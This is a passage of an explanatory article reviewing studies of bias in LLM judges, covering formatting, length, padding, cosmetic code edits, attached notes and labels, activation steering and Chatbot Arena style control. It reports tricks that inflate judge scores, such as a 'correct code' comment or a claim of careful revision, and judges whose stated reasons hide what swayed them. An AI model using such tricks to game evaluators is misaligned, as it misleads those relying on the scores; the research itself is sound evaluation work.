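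Differences in the instructions may explain some of the rest. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their raters to pay "close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which could easily lead people to reward the formatting. Soumik's readers only had to say which version they would rather use.

The edits also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers "more structured", so it could also have put the points in a better order, whereas Soumik's pairs were meant to differ only in markdown. The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues published for removing structure is actually an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user, which is probably a copying mistake in the appendix. If they had used that prompt, the pairs would have differed mainly in flattery, and people would be unlikely to have preferred one side so strongly when they were indifferent to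 flattery elsewhere.

The first study gives stronger evidence that people like structure, because it had 100 pairs and hundreds of raters. The second suggests that people may care much less about markdown itself. Neither study gives a reliable figure for how much a judge should reward formatting.

A judge can have a larger skew than people without making a mistake. Suppose that, for every answer, 57% of readers prefer the markdown version. A judge that always chose markdown would agree with a reader 57% of the time, which is the best possible result. A judge that chose markdown in a random 57% of pairs would match the human skew but agree with a reader only 51% of the time. The large skew becomes misleading when someone treats the judge's win rate as a measure of how much better the answers are, because a 97% win rate suggests a huge advantage when readers may have only a slight preference.

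The gap was even wider for short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge compared stories from reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories from other models. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The study links part of the judge's preference to surface style. The human readers also differed a good deal from one another, which the judge's near-unanimous verdicts did not reflect.

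### Do judges reward length itself?

Longer answers often win when nobody controls for length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries that four models wrote of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, so some of those wins may be due to better content rather than length itself.

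Comparing judges with people on the same pairs helps, because people should also prefer the longer answers if those are better. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Its 15 annotators checked facts where necessary and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, compared with three or four minutes in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Ten of the twelve LLM judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no model from 2026.

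The size of this length bias varied between languages. The annotators for each language also differed in how often they declared a tie on overall quality, doing so in 2% of the Hindi pairs and 33.5% of the Urdu pairs. Only a few people judged each language, so their individual habits may explain some of the variation in bias.

Judges also differ in how they treat length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in three, but none in a Skywork model. Soumik's experiment used an expanded version of each answer, with more elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The judges' scores for length ranged from +0.44 to −0.12.

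In 16 of Soumik's 50 length pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik corrected for this by counting votes for whichever answer was longer, and the table shows the corrected scores. One passage in the paper still says that every judge preferred the shorter version, which the corrected scores contradict. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.27, so only Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter ones could be due to chance.

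All five judges preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore reward added information but also, to some extent, added words.

Answers padded with repetition seem to win much less often than answers that elaborate. *BabelJudge* appended repeated sentences to reference answers and asked a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the padded answer and the original. The model chose the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. *BabelJudge* presents this as evidence that verbosity bias depends on the language.

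The evidence for that is weak. Each percentage comes from 40 judgments on ten answers, so the difference between English and Hindi is three judgments versus ten. The judge also made many other mistakes. Across all the kinds of damage in the benchmark, including cut sentences and wrong numbers, it chose the damaged answer 34% of the time in Swahili and 16.5% in Hindi when it picked a winner. The rate for padding exceeded the overall error rate only in Hindi, though this comparison is rough because the two rates treat ties differently. The Swahili result probably reflects the judge's poor reading of Swahili more than a preference for long answers.

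### Newer judges may penalise padding

Judges released in late 2026 can react to padding in the opposite way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five recent LLM judges: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts, but padding affected all five.

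The padding test used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two equally correct and complete answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. Most earlier tests of verbosity bias pad the worse answer to see whether the judge switches to it. This detects judges that reward padding but misses those that penalise it, because they would stay with the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer.

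A judge may change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate of such changes and called a judge biased only if the remaining rate was clearly above 5%. All five judges exceeded this limit when the better answer was padded. Since the padded answer was the one they should have chosen, the judges must have moved away from it.

That is arguably a fault, since the prompt told the judges to ignore length and, strictly speaking, they disobeyed. But the better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a reader might reasonably switch too. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred the shorter version, so the judges' preferences may have moved closer to people's. Lukassen and colleagues had no human raters, so their experiment can't confirm this.

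They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text. Emotional tone affected these models most. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Accuracy here means choosing the clearer of two correct answers, so the drop is less serious than it sounds. Few people would want a solution to an equation written in an angry or fearful tone, and some might prefer the less clear answer.

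### Cosmetic changes to computer code

Code allows a stricter test. Variable names don't affect whether a program produces the right output, so a judge asked only about correctness should ignore them. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 beginners' programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They changed the programs without altering their behaviour and asked LLM judges whether each program was correct. The judges, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

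Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts on the Python programs changed as follows:

| Version | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| One unused function added | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| Eight unused functions added | 89.3% | 46.7% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 51.8% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 68.8% | 76.5% |

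The first four changes made the judge more likely to call any program correct. With eight unused functions, it accepted more of the correct programs but also more than half of the incorrect ones. Misleading comments made it less likely to accept either kind. Hedges had much the same effect on early judges.

Moon and colleagues suggest that judges mistake long names and extra functions for sophistication. Another explanation, which has little to do with taste, is that judges find it harder to spot mistakes in cluttered code and call a program correct when they don't find any. Either explanation would lead judges to accept more programs, correct and incorrect alike, so the experiment can't separate them.

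The direction of some effects depended on the judge. A single unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages. Random variable names moved verdicts towards "correct" in 80% of cases. Comments had the largest effects. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs in their original form, but 59.8% with comments that misdescribed the task. The comment "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0% to 83.3% and lowered its rejection of incorrect ones from 83.5% to 58.1%.

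Moon and colleagues did not test people. They cite earlier research suggesting that random names would make code harder for people to read, so human reviewers might well have the opposite reaction from the judges.

### Agreeing on the features but not on the winner

People can serve as a baseline only if their preferences are similar enough to form a standard. They may agree about what an answer is like but disagree about whether that makes it better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these questions. Its 21 LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as warmth, specificity and factual accuracy, and chose the better answer as a separate question. Seven people did the same for 23 of the pairs, with two or three attributes each.

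In one pair of answers, a user wants to tell a business partner that the user's company would like to write the first draft of their contract. One answer is a long, friendly message and the other is a short one. All seven people found the short message more direct and the long one warmer, yet four preferred the short message and three the long one. Every LLM judge that gave a clear verdict on directness and warmth agreed with the people, but the LLM judges preferred the long message by 15 to 6.

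In another pair, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In one answer, the chatbot says it has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. In the other, it promises to send the reminder. All seven people found the promise more direct, but they again split four to three over which answer was better. Taste may not be the only reason. If the chatbot can't send reminders, the promise is false, and raters may have differed in whether they thought of that and how much they cared.

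On the 21 pairs that Cao and colleagues selected because LLM judges disagreed on them, two people agreed about an attribute 92.8% of the time but about the winner only 57.6% of the time. Similarly, when two LLM judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

These figures probably overstate the agreement on attributes. For the human study, Cao and colleagues chose pairs with differences that would be easy to see. For the LLM judges, they counted an attribute only if both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the order changed. Only about 22% of comparisons met this condition when the judges had chosen different winners. When unclear answers counted as a separate category, agreement was lower for attributes (kappa of about 0.43) than for winners (about 0.49). This suggests that judges agree well when they both see a clear difference,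 but they often disagree about whether there is one.

Whether an attribute helps an answer win also depends on the source of the labels. More verbose answers tended to win in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A judge that rewards length could therefore look well calibrated on Nectar and biased on PPE Best-of-K.

LLM judges also disagree about facts. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%. Guessing would give about 50%. Cao and colleagues found that both attributes were among those most strongly linked to the overall verdict. Some disagreements that look like differences in style preference may therefore be disagreements about the facts.

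## Do citations, labels and claims attached to an answer change its score?

A judge may react to an answer's length, structure and tone, and also to information attached to it, such as the name of the model that wrote it, earlier reviewers' opinions or a reference that nobody has checked.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven cues, five that add something to the answer and two that change its length or tone. The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, and six models wrote the answers. For each cue, the researchers made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer, for a total of 63,000 altered answers. Seven LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

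One question asks where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at trees. The answer is a forest, because moss and trees are typical of forests. One favourable version adds a note that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality. In the unfavourable version, the figure is 19%.

The table shows how the cues changed the average score from Llama-3.1-8B. The unaltered answers averaged 5.84. The last column is the difference between the two versions.

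| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw AI output that no human reviewed | −0.57 | 1.34 |
| Reviewers | Most liked it | −0.46 | Most disliked it | −1.56 | 1.10 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" | −0.79 | 0.81 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Slightly shorter | −0.60 | 0.76 |
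| Author | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 | 0.75 |
| Model name | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 | 0.24 |

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and these averages leave out the two favourable cues that lowered Llama's scores. With all seven favourable cues included, Llama's average gain drops from 0.24 to about 0.07 points.

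The averages for unfavourable cues may be slightly too high. Llama's average is 0.85 points, but the seven losses in the table average 0.70. The comparison between judges used only some of the questions, which by a rough calculation explains about a fifth of the difference. Most of the rest would be explained if the average left out emotional tone, which had almost no effect.

The researchers conclude that judges penalise bad signs more than they reward good ones. But the experiment had no neutral note, so some of the penalty may come from having a note at all. Llama took off 0.46 points when the note said most reviewers had liked the answer, which is hard to explain as a reaction to praise. It may give lower scores to answers that end with an odd remark in brackets. If any note about reviewers lowered the score by one point, praise itself would add about half a point and criticism itself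 would subtract about half a point, so the two effects would be about equal for this cue. Comparing the positive and negative versions of each note avoids this problem because both contain a note. By that measure, the claim about revision had the largest effect.

An older study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), did include an irrelevant remark. Its test, CALM, covers 12 possible biases in LLM judges. Most of the tests measure how often a judge comparing two answers gives the same verdict before and after an edit. One edit adds a statement that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. Another adds the irrelevant remark that an answer's author loves pasta. Others add an invented book citation or the author's identity. Ye and colleagues found that the more advanced of their six models did well overall but still had significant biases in some tasks.

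CALM put the claim about popular opinion in the judge's instructions, whereas *Inside the Unfair Judge* put its notes inside the response. Claims in the instructions deserve more trust because they come from whoever runs the evaluation, while anyone who writes a response can add a note to it.

### How far do these results apply to ordinary judging?

The judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge* seem to have had little to go on besides the notes, because the prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question. A judge would have to score "the answer is (B)" without knowing what was asked. Judges normally see the question, and one that can check the answer has less reason to rely on other people's opinions, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

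Most of the nine benchmarks also use questions with fixed answers, such as school mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions. These are convenient for this kind of experiment, but LLM judges are most needed for questions without an answer key. Notes could affect scores more on those questions, as tone seems to.

The wording of the prompt also greatly affected the penalty. The main results come from a strict prompt, which told judges that only truly exceptional answers deserve a 7 or higher. With a prompt that only asked judges to be fair, GPT-4.1's average penalty for unfavourable cues rose from 0.36 to 0.75 points. It also grew relative to the spread of the scores, from 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations. Asking GPT-4.1 to explain its reasoning before scoring did not reduce the penalty under either prompt.

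The asymmetry is more convincing under the strict prompt. Unaltered answers averaged 8.46 under the fair prompt and 5.27 under the strict one, so only under the fair prompt did scores have more room to fall than to rise. The strict prompt's instruction to reserve 7 and above for exceptional answers could still have held scores down, but Llama's average rose to 6.61 when a note claimed careful revision, so higher scores were possible.

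### Isn't a bad review evidence?

A note saying that most reviewers disliked an answer is normally a reason to think less of it, and a judge that ignored the note would lose useful information. Suppose half of all answers are good, and such a note accompanies 10% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones. The probability that an answer with the note is good is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%, compared with 50% for all answers.

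In the experiment, the notes were no guide to an answer's quality because the researchers added them to good and bad answers alike, but the judges could not have known that. The same is true of the hedges that Lee and colleagues added to right and wrong answers.

Some of Llama's penalties look like a sensible use of evidence. Missing citations lowered an answer's score by 1.25 points on biomedical research questions but by only 0.41 on school mathematics, where a reader can check the working. The label "known extremist" lowered scores by about two points on two benchmarks that deal with social reasoning and stereotypes, and by between 0.55 and 0.77 points on the other seven.

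The asymmetry is arguably justified. Anyone can say that an answer has been carefully revised, so a judge should give the claim little weight. An author has no obvious reason to admit that an answer is unchecked AI output, so the admission is more believable. On this view, Llama was right to mark down the answers described as unchecked but wrong to reward the claim of revision. Rewarding that claim is also the bigger concern in practice, because anyone who wants a higher score can add it.

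Whether a cue counts as bias depends on what the judge is supposed to score. A truthful report of an answer's earlier reviews should affect a score that estimates how trustworthy the answer is, but not one that describes the quality of its text. Benchmarks usually need a score for text quality, since an earlier verdict would otherwise count twice.

### Did people react to the same notes?

*Inside the Unfair Judge* used human ratings to try to settle the question. Three graduate students in computer science compared answers with and without the added material for four of the cues (reviewers, citations, author and revision). They rated 250 pairs per cue on factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality. On the five-point scale, 3 meant the two versions were equally good, and lower ratings meant the altered version was worse.

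Average ratings of overall quality were 2.97 for reviewers, 2.96 for citations, 2.98 for author and 2.99 for revision. These are all very close to 3, but an ordinary significance test can't show that two values are equal, because it can miss a real difference when the study is too small.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first chose the largest difference that they would consider unimportant, which was 0.30 points. They then tested whether the data could rule out an average of 2.70 or lower and, separately, an average of 3.30 or higher:

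$$t_1 = \frac{\bar r - 2.70}{s/\sqrt{n}} \qquad t_2 = \frac{3.30 - \bar r}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average rating, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of pairs. Both values must exceed about 1.65 for the two versions to count as equivalent at the usual 5% level. Other students rated the cue that changed an answer's length in the same way. Their ratings for overall quality averaged 2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.55 over 250 pairs, which gives values of about 7 and 10, so the edited answers pass easily. All six cues that people rated passed on all four criteria. The researchers did not test the model's name.

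The margin of 0.30 is wide. It is 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, equivalent to almost 0.7 points on the judges' scale from 1 to 10. Llama took off only 0.57 points for unreviewed AI output, so people could have reacted just as strongly and still stayed within the margin. The actual differences were much smaller. None of the four averages for overall quality was more than 0.04 below 3, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale.

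A bigger problem is that the students saw both versions, while each LLM judge saw only one. People who see both copies can easily tell that only the note differs and that they should rate the copies as equal. Someone who saw only the copy with the bad review might have given it a lower score. The experiment shows that people who can compare the copies don't think the notes change the text's quality. To find out whether the notes influence people as they influence LLM judges, different people would have to score each version.

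### What changes inside the judge?

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, its internal state is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). *Inside the Unfair Judge* recorded this state just before the judge gave its score, once for the plain answer and once for the answer with a cue. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the cue changed the state. For each cue, the changes tended to point in similar directions, and the paper summarised them as a single direction.

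They then tested whether this direction affects the score. While Llama read a plain answer, they added the direction to its internal state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the state after one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. This change, which researchers call steering, made the judge score the plain answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting the direction while Llama read an answer with the cue moved the score back towards its original value.

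Any large disturbance might upset a judge, so the researchers repeated the test with random directions of the same strength. They also tried directions that belonged to other cues. The table shows how far each moved the distribution of scores, in points:

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
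| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so the direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. Another cue's direction had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the right one, so the cues seem to partly overlap inside the model.

The common part may reflect only that the judge is about to give a low score. The researchers found the directions using only cases in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, so for unfavourable cues, the state with the cue always led to a much lower score. A direction found this way will partly reflect the coming score, whatever caused it. The part specific to each cue is harder to explain this way.

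Steering also moved scores about twice as far as the written cues did, because the researchers used the strongest steering that met their limits. The steering results therefore don't show how much these directions affect scores when a judge reads an ordinary note. Subtracting the direction removed 52% to 62% of the shift for the three cues they tested, and 45% to 54% in cases that weren't used to find the direction.

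The researchers say that adding the direction is enough to change scores, but they don't claim that this is the only way a cue affects the judge, or the way it normally does. They present steering as a way to study judges, not to correct them. Steering needs access to the model's internal state, which outside users of GPT-4.1 don't have.

Llama's internal state helped predict which answers it would mark down. On three benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, it could tell a marked-down answer from a fairly scored one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that read only the text and 50% for guessing. Such a predictor could flag doubtful scores for a person to check, but each judge would need its own.

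### Do judges admit that a label influenced them?

A judge's explanation often doesn't mention the label, though it is much easier to inspect than the judge's internal state. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. Each answer had an invented label, such as 1950 or 2025 as the year it was written. The judges chose the better answer and gave a short reason, then did so again with the two labels swapped.

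The shift is how much more often a judge picked an answer with one label than with the other. For example, if a judge chose the first answer in 65% of pairs when that answer had the newer date and in 35% when it had the older one, the shift was 30 percentage points.

GPT-4o shifted by exactly that much towards the newer date on factual questions, and it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative texts and never mentioned the date either. Labels that called the authors "educated" and "uneducated" shifted Qwen3-235B by 74 points on creative texts, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned education.

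Judges can also mention a label that barely affects their choices. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, yet neither model's choices shifted by more than three points. Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect on any of the judges. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant demographic effects. Developers may have trained their models to avoid discrimination by race and gender, and paid less attention to dates and education.

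The judges had little opportunity to describe how they decided. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the model had already chosen when it began to explain. The prompt also told it to consider correctness and clarity, which would lead it to write about those. The reasons are still no more useful for detecting bias, since someone who searched GPT-4o's explanations for the influence of dates would have found nothing.

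Marioriyad and colleagues report that labels had more influence on creative texts, with an average shift of 23 points compared with 18 for factual answers. Judges also mentioned the labels in only 2% of their reasons for creative texts, compared with 10% for factual answers. These results fit the idea that judges rely on other signs when quality is a matter of opinion. But at least five of the six judges reacted more strongly to the dates on factual questions, where an old date is a better reason for doubt, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date.

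Each test used 100 pairs, so shifts of a few points could be chance. These include some of the study's results on authorship, such as GPT-4o's six-point preference for human over LLM authors on factual questions. The larger shifts are too large to dismiss as chance, but they come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when told that a label was wrong. Five small open models compared two summaries that said the same thing in different words. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to older software that picks sentences from the source. After the judges had chosen, the researchers told them that the labels were the wrong way round. The judges changed their verdicts in 75% to 85% of cases, but in only 5% to 22% when they had to write down evidence from the texts before choosing.

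The false labels may not have determined the verdicts, since they had hardly shifted the judges' choices in the labels' favour compared with having no labels. The judges may have changed their verdicts because they took the correction as a hint, and they had little reason not to switch when the summaries were equally good. The study gives no margins of error, so it is better evidence that these judges' verdicts were easily changed than that the labels caused them.

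### Statements from a person, a model or "a person from China"

The source named for a statement can also change whether an LLM agrees with it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements, rating each one once with no named source and once with each of nine sources. These sources included a person, people from three countries and several language models.

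When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points over all topics and 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On these topics, Grok 2's agreement dropped by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

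The figures show a less uniform anti-Chinese bias than *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news article about the study, suggests. The article describes a strong bias in all four models, but on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with the same statements without a source.

DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that it was judging whether a statement suited its author, rather than showing distrust of Chinese people. Its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Its agreement also dropped, from 50% to 0%, when Germani and Spitale told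 it that it had written such a statement itself.

In these cases the judge stated its reason, unlike most of the judges that saw dates or levels of education. But these results measure agreement with an opinion, and a fair judge can give high marks to a well-argued essay it disagrees with, so they don't show how much naming an author would change an answer's score.

Authorship also has smaller effects on quality scores, such as the filename effects in *Same Text, Different Filename* and Llama's penalty for the name "GPT-2". Political topics seem to be an extreme case, perhaps because models associate nationality with particular political opinions.

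### Do people rate what they were told to expect?

People also respond to labels when they see only one version. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a chatbot to use for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases for sets of letters. Beforehand, participants saw a page with a model's name and ability scores. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a better model than the one they would use for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

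The description affected people's ratings before they typed anything. On a seven-point scale of intelligence, those who expected a better model gave it an average of 5.46, and those who expected a worse one gave it 4.79. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. After the three tasks, the two groups' ratings had moved towards each other but still differed.

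The study's design makes the narrowing hard to interpret. A description can only exaggerate a model if a better one exists, so the first group used weaker models on average than the second. Their ratings may have fallen partly because their chatbots were worse. The weaker models also make any remaining gap in their favour more striking. The paper's main tests cover the ratings before use and how much they changed, so the size of the remaining gap is less certain than its direction.

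An LLM judge, GPT-5, scored the work people produced with the chatbot. Better models led to better scores, while the description had no clear effect. Whether the chatbot had met people's expectations predicted how their opinions of it changed, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.5 on both scales. The quality of their work didn't predict this change, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11. The comparison somewhat favours expectations, because saying that a chatbot exceeded them is already an opinion of it. GPT-5's scores were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.30 with the human raters' scores, about the same as the raters had with one another.

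These participants rated a chatbot after a whole session, while the students in *Inside the Unfair Judge* compared single answers, so the two results are compatible. People can recognise that a label doesn't change a text when they see the text with and without it, and still be influenced by a label when they have nothing to compare. Most users have a label and nothing to compare, because they know which chatbot they are using and see one answer at a time.

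Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations before they rate an answer. Chatbot Arena's anonymous votes already hide the model's identity, but its reputation may still influence voters who recognise its style.

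## How far do these effects change rankings and trained models?

A biased judge changes a ranking only if the bias helps some systems more than others. Suppose three chatbots deserve average scores of 7.0, 6.8 and 6.5, and a judge adds half a point to every answer with bullet points. If all three always use bullets, they score 7.5, 7.3 and 7.0, and their order stays the same. The order can change if they use bullets at different rates:

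| Chatbot | Deserved score | Answers with bullets | Average bonus | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 10% | 0.05 | 7.05 |
| B | 6.8 | 60% | 0.30 | 7.10 |
| C | 6.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 7.00 |

B now beats A. If the bonus is $b$, the deserved scores are $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the shares of answers with bullets are $p_A$ and $p_B$, this happens whenever

$$b\,(p_B - p_A) > q_A - q_B$$

Whether a bias reorders chatbots therefore depends on how much they differ in style and how close they are in quality, as well as on the size of the bias.

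A shift common to all systems still matters if someone compares the scores with a fixed standard. For example, if a company releases only chatbots that average at least 7, C fails on its deserved score but passes with the bonus. Ratings based on pairwise comparisons have no such standard, because only the differences between them are meaningful. LMArena (2025), formerly Chatbot Arena, sets its scale by fixing the rating of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

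### Selecting research ideas

Language models can produce far more research ideas than anyone can test, so some researchers use an LLM judge to pick the best. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested how style affects this choice. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the style, for example by adding grand visions or overconfident claims. Others remove the substance, add a logical flaw or add useful content, and a few change both style and content.

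The benchmark has three measures. The first, style bias, is the average size of the score difference between a restyled idea and a neutral paraphrase:

$$\text{Style bias} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\,\big|$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both terms, but the two subtractions cancel out.) Recognition of substance is the share of pairs in which the version with better content scores higher. The third measure is the share of pairs in which a strong idea written plainly scores higher than a weak idea presented persuasively.

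The headline results are 0.566 for style bias, 0.504 for recognition and 0.554 for wins over packaging. They are averages over four judges, each tested with no background literature, with papers from the idea's field, and with papers retrieved for that idea. Averaging each judge's results over these three settings gives:

| Judge | Style bias | Recognises substance | Prefers substance to packaging |
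|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 46% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 14% | 12% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, makes all three averages much worse. Without it, they would be 0.43, 62% and 70%.

Ties count as failures in the recognition rate, so a rate of 50.4% doesn't necessarily mean the judge is guessing. A judge that often gives both versions the same score can fall well below 50% without ever preferring the worse one. Ties may partly explain Llama's 14% rate.

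The style measure probably overstates bias. It uses absolute differences, so it counts random variation in a judge's scores as bias. It also averages over five criteria, including clarity, where judges should react to style and where style had its largest effect (1.185 points). If the clarity figure covers the same judges and settings as the average, leaving clarity out would lower the average from 0.566 to about 0.41. Changes in content probably contribute less to the overstatement, because two annotators found the same scientific content in 93.1% of the 320 pairs they checked.

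A judge can also have low style bias because its scores barely respond to anything. DeepSeek-V3.2's style bias fell from 0.487 to 0.202 when its prompt included retrieved papers, but its recognition of substance also fell, from 76% to 40%. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it was given papers from the field, but in that setting it never gave the better content a higher score.

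Ji and colleagues then ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each style, and compared the tops of the lists. The top 5 changed by 4.6% and the top 30 by 15.9%. If these are shares of the places in each set, about five of the top 30 ideas were replaced. Ji and colleagues don't say which judge produced these percentages, so they can't be matched with a row of the table.

All 600 ideas changed style together, so an equal bonus for every idea would not have changed the selection. The changes in the selection must come from styles that helped some ideas more than others, or from random variation, since scoring the same plain texts twice would also change the list a little. Real applicants write in different styles, so a judge that scores grand visions higher would favour the applicants who write them. This could change the selection more than this test did.

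### Adjusting human votes for style

Chatbot Arena's voters choose between models that write very differently, so their taste in style can change the ranking. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. LMSYS, the group that ran the site at the time, added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

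As before, $\xi$ is a model's strength. Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. One regression estimates the strengths and weights together, and the strengths become the adjusted ratings.

LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their total. For answers of lengths $a$ and $b$, the length feature is $(a-b)/(a+b)$, which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights of different features are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

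Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one rescaled unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points.

These are some of the changes in overall rank:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
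| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

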